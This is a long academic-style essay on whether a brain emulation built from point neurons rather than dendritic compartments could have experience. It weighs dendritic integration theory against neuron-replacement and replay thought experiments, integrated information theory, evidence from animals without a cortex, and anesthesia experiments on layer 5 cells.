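A functionalist can agree that no human is conscious without coupling inside layer 5 pyramidal cells, and still expect an emulation without dendrites to have experience. Computational functionalism is the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever performs them. On that view, coupling matters because of how it makes a cell affect other cells, and a model can produce the same effect without dendrites.

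### What a substitute for a layer 5 cell would have to do

A cell's output depends on everything that has reached it so far:

$$S(t) = F\big(s_1,\, s_2,\, \dots,\, s_N;\; m\big)$$

$S(t)$ is the output at time $t$, $N$ is the number of synapses, and $s_i$ is the full history of signals arriving at synapse $i$ up to time $t$. $m$ is the history of chemicals such as acetylcholine and noradrenaline, which change how the cell responds. $F$ is whatever rule the real cell follows.

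This equation contains no dendritic voltage. A multicompartment model computes $F$ by solving for hundreds of voltages, but a device that got the same answers by another method would have exactly the same effects on the rest of the brain. The device would still have to track which synapse received each signal, even though it has no branches, because clustered signals have effects that scattered ones don't.

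The device also needs a memory, because the effect of apical input depends on firing and inhibition up to several hundred milliseconds earlier. It needs a much longer memory to reproduce learning, because even apical input that never reaches the cell body may change the strength of some synapses, and so change how the cell responds the next day. A device that didn't reproduce these changes would gradually stop responding as the cell does.

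### Replacing the cells one at a time

The best-known argument that such a device would be good enough began as a reply to the philosopher John Searle's claim that running a program can't by itself give a computer understanding. Pylyshyn (1980), in *The "causal power" of machines*, imagined surgeons replacing more and more of someone's brain cells with chips, each with the same input-output function as the cell it replaced. If Searle were right, the person would go on talking as before but would eventually "stop meaning anything by it". Pylyshyn thought this discredited Searle's view. He was writing about meaning, but later papers, including *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025), describe his thought experiment as one about consciousness.

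Chalmers (1995) developed the version about experience in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.) Chalmers defends a principle of organizational invariance, which says that if a system is conscious, any system with the same functional organization, at a fine enough grain, has the same experiences. A system's functional organization is its components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the others and on outside input. The grain is fine enough if it determines how the system would behave in any situation. Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough for a brain.

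To apply the argument to layer 5, suppose that while a woman watches a basketball game, surgeons replace one of her layer 5 pyramidal cells with a device that computes $F$. The device receives signals from the same axons and sends the same signals at the same times, but nothing in it corresponds to the voltage along a dendrite. The surgeons then replace the rest of these cells one by one. The procedure is less extensive than the one Chalmers describes, because all her other cells stay biological. Each of those cells receives the same signals it would have received without the replacements. Bursts still reach the higher-order thalamus, and its return signals still change what the devices send. She cheers at the same moments and describes the players' uniforms in the same words as she would have with her original cells.

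Suppose that by the end she has no experience. It must have disappeared either at a single replacement or gradually. If it disappeared at a single replacement, one cell made the difference between a full field of experience and none, and the surgeons could turn her experience on and off by swapping that cell and its device. Chalmers points out that no known fundamental law has a jump of that kind. If it faded, at some point she was seeing a washed-out pink while she said, and judged, that the uniforms were bright red. Chalmers finds it very implausible that someone who wasn't ill, distracted or irrational could be so wrong about her own experience, and concludes that it never faded.

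Searle had suggested that she might instead notice herself going blind and listen in horror as her own voice reported a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in her brain could support the horror, because her remaining neurons are doing what they did before and beliefs depend on what a brain does.

Getting from a head full of devices to an emulation on a computer takes one more step. Chalmers extends the series to a crowd of people passing signals to each other, and then to one person doing everyone's work and keeping the records on paper. If that extension is sound, a single computer could run all the devices. Theories that tie consciousness to particular hardware reject the extension.

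### What the constituent reading has to give up

On the gate reading, coupling matters because it controls activity across the cortex and thalamus. The devices preserve that activity, so the argument is hardly needed. Someone who thinks experience consists partly of events inside the dendrite has to say that the woman lost her experience. They would most naturally deny the premise that a rational, attentive person can't be badly mistaken about what she is experiencing.

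Researchers infer what people experience mainly from their reports, and what animals experience from trained responses. If removing the dendrites could remove experience but leave every report unchanged, no experiment on perception could detect the loss. Findings that coupling accompanies perception would then support the gate reading and the constituent reading equally, so the constituent reading would have no experimental support of its own.

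That isn't a refutation, because a defender can say that reports are reliable in intact brains, where dendritic events and judgements occur together, and that the surgery separates them. Chalmers presents the reliability of introspection as a fact about the conscious beings we know, and all the humans among them have had apical dendrites.

Chalmers's second argument adds a switch. Surgeons install the devices for one patch of visual cortex next to the original cells, and the switch determines which set is connected. If experience depended on the cells, her colours would come and go as someone flipped the switch, and she would notice nothing. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, doesn't find this absurd. If the front of the brain receives the same signal, introspection could easily miss a change in experience. I/O matching guarantees that she would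 notice nothing whether or not her experience changed, so her failure to notice is poor evidence that it stayed the same.

Philosophers also dispute whether the woman is as healthy as the argument requires. People with the rare condition Anton syndrome are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers sets such cases aside because those patients' reasoning is impaired. Mogensen (2025) reports in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Ned Block objects that introspection as mistaken as hers is naturally called a malfunction. Replying that it can't be a malfunction because her functional organization is intact would assume what the argument is supposed to prove.

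Mogensen's own solution avoids massive error by supposing that an experience is a pattern of activity across the whole brain, and that it is vague what counts as a brain. Halfway through the replacements, there may be no fact about whether the original experience is still there, but there is definitely no other experience in its place, so nobody is definitely conscious and badly mistaken. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers gradually replace with gold. At some point it becomes indeterminate whether the pedestal holds a bronze of Aristotle, but it never holds a bronze of anyone else.

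The escape works only if the parts of the pattern aren't conscious by themselves. Otherwise the surgeons could begin with the cells that deal with vision, and the woman would definitely be conscious and definitely lack visual experience, yet still be certain that she could see. The escape is therefore unavailable to a theory that puts experience in individual cells, as Sevush's does. It is available to a theory on which dendritic events count only as parts of a cortex-wide pattern, if the theory's defenders also accept that consciousness has vague boundaries. Mogensen adds that theories which place visual experience in local activity at the back of the brain weaken the trust in introspection that Chalmers relies on, because local activity need not be available for report. The replacement argument makes the constituent reading harder to defend but doesn't rule it out.

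### Artificial neurons that are similar enough

*The conductor model of consciousness* (Benitez, Pennartz and Senn, 2024) gives a more detailed version of the thought experiment, in response to some critics who object that chips are too unlike neurons to replace even one. A baby is born with a degenerating cortex, and doctors implant a flexible neuromorphic chip, which is hardware that imitates neurons and synapses. The chip learns alongside the child's brain. It receives touch, sight and sound, helps the child move and speak, and eventually helps process feelings. Engineers then use what they have learned from many such implants to build a complete artificial brain for a robot. Benitez and colleagues see no reason why the whole brain could not be conscious if every piece of it can help produce a patient's conscious experience.

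This argument moves too quickly from the parts to the whole. Each implant worked next to living cortex, so a defender of the constituent reading can attribute all the experience to that cortex. A patient who has had the chip since infancy also has no earlier experience to compare with the present one. The argument therefore needs support from the fading-qualia argument. The scenario adds a more realistic standard, because the artificial neurons only have to work with the biological ones, not copy them perfectly.

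It is telling that Benitez and colleagues hold this view while following dendritic integration theory closely. They take a calcium spike in a layer 5 cell to mark a match between sensory input and expectation, and they write the activity of the cell body as a product:

$$x \cdot G(E(x))$$

$x$ is the sensory input to the basal dendrites. $E$ turns it into a more abstract description, and $G$ uses the description to generate what the input should look like, which arrives at the apical dendrites. A chip can multiply two numbers without a dendrite. (Taken literally, the product would silence the cell whenever feedback stopped, whereas real cells still respond to basal input alone, so the formula needs another term.)

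They don't think behaviour is enough to establish consciousness. Their extended Turing test also requires an examiner to open the system and look for counterparts of the circuits that support consciousness in mammals. The test's three criteria concern networks and what they do, and none mentions compartments.

### Three emulations that are easy to confuse

The phrase "an emulation without dendrites" can mean two different models, and a model with dendrites can fail too. The table compares these models using a cell like those in the 1999 experiment, which fires one spike in response to basal input and a burst of three when apical input follows at the right moment.

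| Emulation | Output to basal input alone | Output with well-timed apical input | Experience on the gate reading | Experience on the constituent reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Point neurons that omit the effect of coupling | 1 | 1 | Lost or reduced | Lost |
| (b) Point neurons with an added unit or rule that restores it | 1 | 3 | Kept | Lost |
| (c) Explicit compartments with the right channels | 1 | 3 | Kept | Kept, if a simulated dendritic event is enough |

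Suppose 100 cells each respond to a scene with one action potential, and 20 of them also receive feedback because they represent what the person is looking for. With coupling, those 20 cells fire three action potentials each, so they send 60 of the 140 total, or 43 percent. In point neurons without coupling, they send 20 of 100, so the rest of the brain gets a much weaker indication of what matters.

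A modeller could strengthen the feedback synapses to make up for this. A threshold provides some amplification, because feedback too weak to fire a cell alone can add action potentials to a response already under way. But with stronger synapses, the cell would respond to strong feedback as it does to sensory input, and enough feedback would make it signal an edge or a face that isn't there.

An emulation of this kind should therefore have trouble picking out faint or attended objects and using context to read an ambiguous mark. If DIT is right that bursts keep the loop with the thalamus going, the emulation might not wake up at all. Its builders would probably notice that something was wrong.

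The replacement argument does not show that such an emulation would have experience. Chalmers says that if a silicon system fails to duplicate the original's organization, the principle "does not even come into play". So a functionalist and a supporter of DIT can agree that this emulation might lack experience.

The loss would be silent only if the emulation also produced normal behaviour by some route that doesn't supply what experience needs. For example, the builders might adjust millions of synapses until the behaviour was normal, with other circuits doing the selecting and the thalamic loop nearly idle. On the gate reading, experience could then be missing from a system that passed every behavioural test. But the builders could check for this by comparing the emulation's internal activity with recordings from real brains. If the activity matched as well, only something like the constituent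 reading would still imply a loss, and no recording of firing could confirm that loss.

Adding a single unit to a point-neuron model can be enough to recover the basic burst. How good a substitute the model is depends on how much of $F$ it reproduces. A rule fitted only to waking cells, with the strength of amplification fixed, would leave out the chemicals in $m$, so the emulation could not decouple when it was supposed to sleep. A rule that used one total for all apical input would miss the difference between clustered and scattered synapses. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (Farisco, Evers and Changeux, 2024) cites the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's point that functional similarity comes in degrees, and models of this kind will differ a good deal in how much of $F$ they reproduce.

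Explicit compartments don't guarantee coupling. On the gate reading, a detailed model that lacked the calcium channels near the apical dendrite's fork would be a worse candidate for experience than a point neuron with a rule that reproduces the coupling.

### Same outputs, different insides

The functionalist case is most vulnerable where it treats the inside of a cell as irrelevant. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* considers the doctrine that two systems with the same actual and possible behaviour could process information differently, and that this difference bears on whether the behaviour is intelligent. The usual example is a lookup table, which stores the right response to every possible history of input and only has to find it. Few people think a lookup table that replaced a brain would experience anything. If perfect outputs aren't enough when replacing a whole brain, it is fair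 to ask why they should be enough when replacing a cell.

Part of the answer is that nobody could build the table. Treat each of a layer 5 cell's 10,000 or so synapses as either active or silent in every millisecond, and let the table look back only 100 ms. It needs an entry for every combination of a million yes-or-no facts:

$$2^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 10^{301{,}030}$$

A device that fits in a skull has to compute its output instead, and having to match the cell limits how it can do so. If two histories of input would lead the real cell to respond differently later, they must leave the device in different states. So the device has to preserve any differences in apical input, basal input and recent firing that will affect the output, but it doesn't have to store them in separate places or as voltages.

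That deals with devices anyone could build, but the objection is about principle. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers, 2011) ties the mind to patterns of causal organization. Replacing a whole brain with a table removes the brain's pattern, whereas replacing one cell with a table leaves the pattern among cells intact. This reply works if the pattern among cells is the one that matters. The neuron is a natural level to choose, but Chalmers's test for a fine enough grain, which is whether the organization determines behaviour, doesn't by itself single it out. The whole brain, treated as one component with an astronomical number of states, also passes that test, and a table could share its organization.

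Functionalists have long disagreed about how fine-grained the relevant organization is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes Andy Clark's "microfunctionalism", which locates it at a fine grain, such as the level of neural networks. Clark grants that experience could be absent from a system that matched the brain only in large units. A defender of the constituent reading can go one level finer and say that the relevant organization includes the interaction between parts of a dendrite. This defender is still a functionalist, who accepts an emulation with compartments and rejects one that has the right outputs but a different interior.

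Pylyshyn's challenge to Searle was "Let Searle name the level", and a machine could simulate it. The same challenge applies here. "The compartment" is a clear answer, but anyone who gives it must still explain why they chose that level over the whole cell or the single channel, and the experiments behind DIT don't provide a reason.

Farisco and colleagues report an argument by Rosa Cao that complex, integrated functions constrain the physical structure beneath them more tightly than functions that split into independent parts. If the $F$ of a layer 5 cell is intricate enough, the only workable substitute for the dendrite might be something organized very much like one. Chalmers can reply that his principle is conditional, so if nothing else can match a neuron, there is no duplicate to disagree about. That saves the principle but is little help to someone building an emulation, who will have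 an approximate match and needs to know whether it is close enough. Some mismatch must be tolerable, since the molecules in every neuron change from moment to moment and people's experience seems to survive it. The thought experiment can't show how much, because it assumes a perfect match.

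## Views on which adding compartments would not settle the question

The choice between point neurons and compartments matters for experience only if a digital emulation could have experience, and only if human experience depends on cortical pyramidal cells. Some critics hold that no program on a conventional computer would be conscious, even if it gave every neuron a thousand compartments. Others hold that experience doesn't need the cortex, in which case an emulation could model the cortex badly and still have experience.

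### Computation that depends on the tissue

One objection to digital emulation comes from Aru, who helped develop DIT. *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness* (Milinkovic and Aru, 2025) proposes biological computationalism, the view that brains compute, but that the computation can't be separated from the physical material that performs it. In an ordinary computer, the two can be separated because chips with quite different circuits can run the same program if they share an instruction set, the fixed list of operations a processor offers. Milinkovic and Aru think brains have no comparable separation between computation and hardware.

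They argue in part that brains mix discrete and continuous processes. An action potential is a discrete event, but the voltages, ion flows and chemical gradients behind it vary smoothly. Some neurons never fire action potentials and signal with graded voltages instead, which can carry more information per second. Groups of active neurons also produce electric fields that, without synapses, make nearby cells slightly more or less likely to fire.

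Milinkovic and Aru also argue that the brain's scales are inseparable. Ion channels, dendrites, circuits and whole-brain rhythms affect one another so closely that changing the "implementation" changes the computation. Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru’s Biological Computationalism* quotes the paper's slogan, "the substrate is the algorithm". Milinkovic attributes this inseparability to energy limits. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts, and on this account separate machinery for each scale would use too much energy, so evolution reused the same parts at several scales.

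Dendrites are among the main examples. Their local spikes can travel towards the cell body or away from it, so the effect of an input depends on what arrived earlier and in what order. Milinkovic contrasts dendrites with the units of artificial neural networks, which add their weighted inputs into one sum.

A multicompartment model reproduces local spikes and their dependence on the order of inputs, but it is still a set of equations that a processor solves in small time steps. By Milinkovic and Aru's standard, it approximates a continuous process without being one, and dividing the dendrite into 1,000 compartments instead of 10 only improves the approximation. The same objection would apply if a modeller added equations for the electric fields and the chemistry of energy use.

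Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026) denies making a "biology or nothing" argument that would limit consciousness to living tissue. Other hardware might qualify, perhaps neuromorphic chips or devices that compute with fluids or fields. Milinkovic regards the theory's conditions as necessary at best, so a machine that met them might still not be conscious.

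The evidence that these features matter for consciousness is thin. Milinkovic and colleagues measured how much the brain's large-scale activity depends on its small-scale activity, and found more dependence during wakefulness than under the anesthetics propofol and xenon. Ketamine sometimes raised this dependence, which may fit a link to consciousness, since people often report dreamlike experiences on ketamine. REM sleep lowered it, which fits such a link badly, since people have vivid dreams then. A simulated brain could show the same dependence, so the measure doesn't distinguish brains from computers.

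### What a digital approximation leaves out

*Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) identifies the main gap in Milinkovic and Aru's argument. They haven't established, it objects, that hybrid dynamics and inseparable scales make up consciousness rather than being how biology happens to implement it. SelfAwarePatterns' *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) repeats the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's question of why these features would be essential to consciousness when they aren't essential to motor control. The circuits that move an arm are just as continuous and energy-constrained, yet digital controllers move robot arms.

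A more specific worry is that a digital copy of a brain would eventually drift away from the original, because a computer stores each voltage with finite precision and tiny differences grow in a chaotic system. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, reply that simulated weather soon departs from the real weather but still captures how hurricanes form, how big they get and how fast they move. Chaotic systems stay within a limited range of patterns, and a digital model can reproduce those patterns without following any one path exactly.

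Physics also limits how much exact continuity could matter. Heat makes the voltage across any piece of membrane jitter, with a typical size of

$$V_{noise} = \sqrt{\frac{kT}{C}}$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, $T$ is the absolute temperature and $C$ is the capacitance of the piece. A stretch of dendrite 1 µm thick and 32 µm long has a capacitance of about 1 picofarad, so at body temperature its voltage jitters by about 65 µV. A standard 32-bit number can represent voltages near 70 mV in steps of about 0.0075 µV, which is nearly 9,000 times finer. (Errors from the time steps can be larger, but a modeller can shrink the steps.) If experience depended on following one exact path, ordinary body heat would already have disrupted it.

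None of this refutes the view that the continuity has to be real, however good the imitation. Klatzmann and Doerig argue that no experiment could support such a claim. Their example is a blind patient who reported seeing simple shapes when researchers stimulated his visual cortex through implanted electrodes. His report is the only evidence that he saw anything. Nobody could detect a loss of experience that left every report unchanged, and the same problem arises for the constituent reading and the neuron-replacement argument.

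The testable alternative is that biology gives brains some ability that no digital machine can have. Its supporters have to name the ability, show that machines can't have it, and show that experience depends on it. Klatzmann and Doerig consider dendritic integration as a candidate. They say that experiments link it to consciousness, but that nobody has shown its crucial features to be impossible outside biology. That seems right, and at least the electrical features seem possible in a digital machine, since ordinary multicompartment equations describe them.

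Some critics of functionalism would accept that their view goes beyond what behaviour can show. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) holds that consciousness requires a system with a stake in its own continued existence, and that no description of the system's causal organisation can supply that stake. On this view, even living neurons wouldn't be enough if engineers used them merely as a medium for computation. An emulation that copied every ion channel would not be conscious, however detailed its dendrites, because it would have no metabolism of its own to keep going.

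### Replaying a brain's own activity

Two of DIT's authors have also argued against functionalism with an argument that doesn't mention continuity or energy. *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2022) describes a thought experiment in which experimenters record every action potential in a woman's brain while she watches a green light and presses a button to report it. They then alter her brain in steps, and the reader has to decide at each step whether she still sees green.

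1. Electrodes at the cell bodies force every neuron to fire exactly as it did in the recording. The neurons no longer make each other fire, because the electrodes override every other influence on the cell body. She presses the button again.
2. The experimenters use light to block every synapse. The electrodes keep the firing unchanged.
3. Surgeons cut out her visual cortex and move it away while the replay continues. Repeating this eventually leaves single neurons scattered about, each firing on schedule.

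Anyone who thinks that firing causes experience has to accept that scattered neurons can produce an experience of green, or explain why the experience stops when the firing hasn't changed. The obvious answer is that it stops at step 1, but that would mean experience requires neurons to cause one another's activity as well as fire.

Gidon and colleagues consider a case in which an electrode at the cell body takes over the function of the apical dendrite. They call DIT "agnostic" about whether the dendrite's influence matters in itself or only through the firing it produces. This is about the plainest statement DIT's developers have made that the theory leaves open whether the gate or the constituent reading is correct.

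On the constituent reading, experience consists partly in calcium spikes, so it could survive until step 2, when the tuft loses its input. In step 1 the synapses still work, so each tuft receives the same signals as before, and each cell body still sends action potentials back up the dendrite. Calcium spikes should therefore occur when they did before. Gidon and colleagues could respond by recording and replaying the dendritic events as well, as they suggest for other processes inside cells, and the puzzle about scattered tissue would return.

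*Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025), by the same three researchers, simulates a version of the first step. The artificial subject has five identical single-compartment neurons and two input nodes that stand for the route from the eyes. The neurons form a ring, and each receives signals from the three before it. Green light switches on both input nodes, and all five neurons fire. Red or blue light switches on at most one node, and only one neuron fires.

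The researchers recorded each neuron's voltage under green light and then replayed it with a simulated voltage clamp, a device that compares a cell's voltage with a target and injects current to correct any difference:

$$I_{clamp}(t) = g\,\big[V_{rec}(t) - V(t)\big]$$

$V_{rec}$ is the recorded voltage, $V$ is the cell's voltage now, and $g$ sets how strongly the clamp corrects. In the crucial case, the subject sees green light during the replay of the green recording.

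| Light | Clamp | What the network does | Current from the clamp | Could a different light change the activity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Off | All five neurons fire | None | Yes |
| Red | On, replaying green | All five neurons fire | Supplies the missing input | No |
| Green | On, replaying green | All five neurons fire | None | No |

With green light and the clamp on, the neurons drive each other exactly as they would with the clamp off, but the network can no longer respond to red or blue light. On the usual functionalist account, a computation includes its counterfactuals, the rules for what the system would do with other inputs. The clamp removes all of these and leaves one fixed sequence, so the system no longer performs the original computation. If experience depends on that computation, switching on a device that injects no current can alter or abolish the experience.

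Gidon and colleagues find this paradoxical and think it counts against the idea that consciousness arises from computation, in machines or in brains. They suggest that consciousness may depend instead on "natural counterfactuals", the ways a brain's physical makeup would let it respond, which nobody can erase without altering the brain itself. They conclude that the risk is attributing consciousness to machines that don't have it.

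The simulation illustrates the argument more than it tests it, because the equation guarantees zero current whenever the voltages match. In a living brain they would never match exactly, because random molecular noise would keep pushing each cell away from its recording and the clamp would keep correcting it, as noted in the article. The clamp is completely idle only in a simulation without noise, so the paradox applies more cleanly to an emulation than to a person. Adding dendrites would not resolve the paradox, because an emulation with 1,000 compartments per neuron would need 1,000 clamps per neuron, and all of them could be idle in the same way.

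A functionalist can respond by accepting that counterfactuals matter. According to *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), a replayed recording isn't the original computation, because changing one of its intermediate states doesn't have the effects it would have in the original. If a neuron in the clamped network is nudged, the clamp pushes it back, whereas in the free network the nudge can spread. The clamp therefore changes what the network can do, even if the change doesn't show on this occasion. A drawback of this response is that it makes a person's experience depend partly on what would happen in situations that never arise.

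In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) define the relevant organisation by how a system's internal parts would respond to interventions, and leave it to theories of consciousness to specify which interventions count. If an intervention on the apical tuft counts, a point neuron lacks part of that organisation even when its output is perfect. Kanai and Ma argue that anyone who denies consciousness to a simulation has to identify the structure it lacks, though they don't claim that present digital systems are conscious.

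Functionalists can instead reject the role of counterfactuals and say that experience depends on what the neurons actually do to one another. The subject then stays conscious while the clamp is idle, and loses experience only if the replay overwrites the neurons' influence on each other. This keeps the verdict most people would want, but it requires an account of causation that doesn't depend on what would have happened otherwise. The philosopher David Lewis held that one event causes another if the second wouldn't have occurred without the first. With the clamp on, a neuron would have fired even if its neighbour hadn't, so on Lewis's account even an idle clamp breaks the causal link between them. Gidon and colleagues avoid this problem by adopting a mechanistic account of causation. Rejecting counterfactuals altogether also revives an objection raised by Hilary Putnam and John Searle, that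 if a computation requires only a certain sequence of states, such sequences are so easy to find that even a rock would perform it.

The replay argument therefore makes functionalism harder to accept but does not refute it. Its strength depends on how absurd it seems that an idle device could matter, and Gidon and colleagues acknowledge that one of functionalism's main rivals also implies this.

### Integrated information theory and the machine underneath

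Integrated information theory (IIT), a rival theory, holds that consciousness corresponds to the causal power that a physical system has over itself. Its measure, $\Phi$, is roughly how much of this power the system would lose if it were divided into parts in the least damaging way. A brain whose neurons are all silent can have a high $\Phi$, because $\Phi$ depends on how the neurons could affect each other.

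Software has no such causal power apart from the hardware that runs it. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) describe a network of four binary units with a $\Phi$ of 391.25, and a computer of 117 units that always produces the same output as the network but has a $\Phi$ below 6. According to *Only what exists can cause* (2022), the computer's causal structure would also be the same whatever system it simulated. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Koch argued that even a brain simulation that included the biophysics of every synapse would be unconscious, just as a simulated giant star doesn't bend space around the computer.

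Under IIT, whether a computer is conscious would not depend on whether it was simulating point neurons or full dendrites. But applying the 117-unit result to a real computer requires an inference, and Tononi and Koch wrote only that they "suspect" a computer would break into many small complexes. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports that Chalmers has asked why IIT should rule out conventional computers.

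Under integrated information theory (IIT), silicon hardware could be conscious. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) allows that an artificial brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious. If that is right, a chip with physical point neurons wired to each other like a cortex might be a better candidate for consciousness than a supercomputer simulating every dendrite. The dendritic theories suggest the opposite ranking.

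### Rats and children without a cortex

The opposite challenge is that apical dendrites may not be needed for consciousness, even in mammals. Suzuki and Aru acknowledge the evidence from decorticate cats and rats but set the debate aside. Björn Merker's *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), one of the reviews they cite, reports that rats that lose the cortex soon after birth grow up to eat, groom, play, swim, mate and defend themselves. A casual observer might notice nothing wrong, although an experienced one could pick them out by their posture and movement. Merker concludes that the upper brainstem can support a basic form of consciousness by bringing together the animal's needs, surroundings and possible actions.

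Merker also describes children with hydranencephaly, in which fluid replaces most of the cerebral hemispheres, usually because of damage before birth. Merker spent a week with five of these children and their families. The children smiled and laughed, fussed when something upset them, and preferred some people and situations to others. An earlier report by Shewmon, Holmes and Byrne, *Consciousness in congenitally decorticate children* (1999), describes four children aged 5 to 17 who could tell familiar people from strangers, had musical preferences and learned simple associations.

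It is uncertain how much this shows. Many such children keep fragments of cortex, although these don't match their abilities well. Their hearing is often better than their vision, even though the surviving tissue is often in visual areas. A brain that develops without a cortex may also organise itself differently from one that loses its cortex later. Behaviour is also not always reliable evidence of experience. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex can locate objects that they insist they can't see, a condition called blindsight, so pathways outside the cortex can guide an action without experience that the person can report.

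Blindsight is a weaker comparison for emotion. The children show pleasure and distress that fit their circumstances, and such behaviour is much of the evidence anyone has about what infants with a cortex feel. A supporter of DIT can still reject this evidence, but anyone who considers it good evidence in the children needs a reason to ignore it in an emulation. The obvious reason is that the children share a great deal of biology with people who can describe their experience, which does not depend on dendrites in layer 5.

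### Birds and insects

Birds have large forebrains but no six-layered cortex, so they have no layer 5 pyramidal cells with tufts in layer 1. Nieder, Wagener and Rinnert (2020), in *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird*, trained two carrion crows to report whether they had seen a faint grey square. A coloured cue told the crows how to respond only after the square had disappeared, so they couldn't prepare the movement while looking. Early activity in the crows' forebrain neurons mostly varied with the square's brightness. Later activity matched the crow's upcoming report, even when identical squares led to different reports.

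Researchers treat the same pattern of neural activity in monkeys as a sign of conscious perception. It doesn't prove conscious perception in monkeys or crows, because neurons that track a report could be tracking an unconscious decision. But the result gives no reason to accept it as evidence in monkeys and reject it in crows.

The case for insects is weaker. Solvi, Gutierrez Al-Khudhairy and Chittka (2020), in *Bumble bees display cross-modal object recognition*, found that bees that had learned to tell cubes from spheres by touch in the dark could then tell them apart by sight, and vice versa. This suggests that bees have some representation of shape shared by touch and sight, but they could have one without feeling anything. Barron and Klein (2016), in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness*, argue from anatomy that parts of the insect brain do the same job as the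 vertebrate midbrain, modelling the animal's position in the world, and that this is enough for experience. If they are right that the midbrain can support experience, their argument reinforces Merker's, but otherwise the insect case loses most of its support.

In their 2025 article, Gidon, Aru and Larkum write that growing evidence supports the common-sense view that animals share core capacities for consciousness with humans. They don't say which animals. If they mean to include birds, then Aru and Larkum, who helped propose DIT, accept that experience can occur without the cells the theory describes.

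### What it costs to limit the theory

A defender of DIT would naturally reply that it covers only consciousness in mammals, or only the kind of consciousness that a cortex supports. Aru, Larkum and Shine limit their claims to mammals, and Phillips and colleagues think it implausible that only mammals are conscious. Under either restriction, crows and bees are no longer counterexamples.

A defender of DIT can add that the theory still covers an emulation of a human brain, because the emulation copies a mammalian brain. If DIT is right, a human brain without coupling becomes something like a human brain under anesthesia, not a crow's brain, because the rest of its circuits depend on a signal that no longer arrives. So the crow's case doesn't settle the matter in favour of point neurons.

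But if the crow is conscious, something other than apical dendrites can do what experience requires. This is consistent with the gate reading, on which an emulation could use a substitute too. It is harder to reconcile with the constituent reading, because experience would have to consist partly of dendritic events in mammals and of something else in birds. Defenders of that reading would need a reason to accept an alternative in birds but not in an emulation, and the experiments on layer 5 cells don't provide one.

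Restricting DIT to cortical consciousness is a larger concession. If children without a cortex feel pleasure and distress, then losing coupling would not remove all experience from a human brain, and a point-neuron emulation might have these feelings too. DIT could then support only the claim that the emulation lacked experience that depends on the cortex, such as detailed sight or reflection. Pleasure and distress might matter more in deciding how to treat the emulation.

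Merker's view doesn't imply that a point-neuron emulation would have even this basic experience. Brainstem neurons have dendrites too, and many communicate through slow chemical signals that simple models leave out. Adding compartments to models of layer 5 neurons wouldn't show whether a cruder model of brainstem neurons would be adequate.

| View | Point-neuron emulation | Emulation with full dendrites |
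|---|---|---|
| Biological computationalism | No experience on a conventional computer | No experience on a conventional computer, though it approximates the brain better |
| Replay argument | Performing the right computation gives no reason to expect experience | Performing it in more detail gives no further reason |
| Integrated information theory | Almost certainly none on a conventional computer; possible on a chip with physically connected neurons | The same, because the hardware decides |
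| Experience without a cortex | Basic experience is possible if the copy of the brainstem is good enough | Basic experience is possible on the same condition; better cortical cells might enrich it |
| DIT restricted to mammals, gate reading | Depends on whether something else replaces the effect of coupling | Possible if the compartments reproduce coupling |

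## Do anesthesia and sleep remove consciousness by decoupling apical dendrites?

According to DIT, when a mammal loses consciousness, signals in its apical dendrites should stop reaching the cell bodies of its layer 5 cells, and they should start reaching them again when it wakes. Physiologists can test this most conveniently with anesthesia, because they can turn it on and off in the same animal. Sleep is a useful second case because it needs no drug and includes dreams.

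### Light on the tuft

Much of DIT is based on an experiment that Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum published in 2020. They imitated feedback to the tuft to see whether it reached the cell body. They used mice whose layer 5 cells carried a light-sensitive channel, and they built a tiny optical probe that lit only the far ends of the apical dendrites. The light opened the channels and raised the voltage there. Electrodes along the dendrites recorded field potentials, the small voltages outside cells that sum the activity of many neurons.

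Suzuki and Aru recount that in awake mice, the light quickly made the cells fire. Under anesthesia, the signal weakened on its way down the dendrite and evoked few or no action potentials. Isoflurane (an inhaled gas), urethane (an injected drug used only in animals) and a mixture of ketamine and xylazine all had this effect.

This effect was more specific than a general quietening of the brain, because many earlier studies had shown that sensory input arriving near the cell body can still make pyramidal cells fire in an anesthetized animal. The light also bypassed the synapses on the tuft, so reduced glutamate release there can't explain why the signal failed. But the light excited many tufts together. In an awake cortex the first cells to fire would excite their neighbours, so weaker connections between cells under anesthesia could account for part of the difference.

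Suzuki and Larkum also found ways to decouple the dendrites without an anesthetic. According to the Einstein Center for Neurosciences Berlin's *General Anesthesia Decouples Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, a summary that shares the paper's title, blocking the metabotropic receptors for glutamate and acetylcholine had the same effect as anesthesia, as did silencing the higher-order thalamus. *Sevoflurane Inhibits Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons via Kv1.2‐Dependent Modulation of Subthreshold Currents* (2026) reports that Suzuki and Larkum silenced the thalamus's posteromedial nucleus with muscimol, a drug that imitates the brain's main inhibitory transmitter.

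These results show that coupling depends on the receptors and on the thalamus, as DIT requires. They don't show that decoupling the dendrites makes a mouse lose consciousness, because the probe measured coupling in only one patch of cortex, and nobody would expect an animal to pass out when a single patch fails.

Phillips, Bachmann and Storm had offered two explanations of anesthesia. Their main one was that apical input gets through in every cell, and their alternative was that anesthetics silence apical input. Suzuki and Larkum's finding that hardly any gets through also counts against the main explanation and fits the alternative better.

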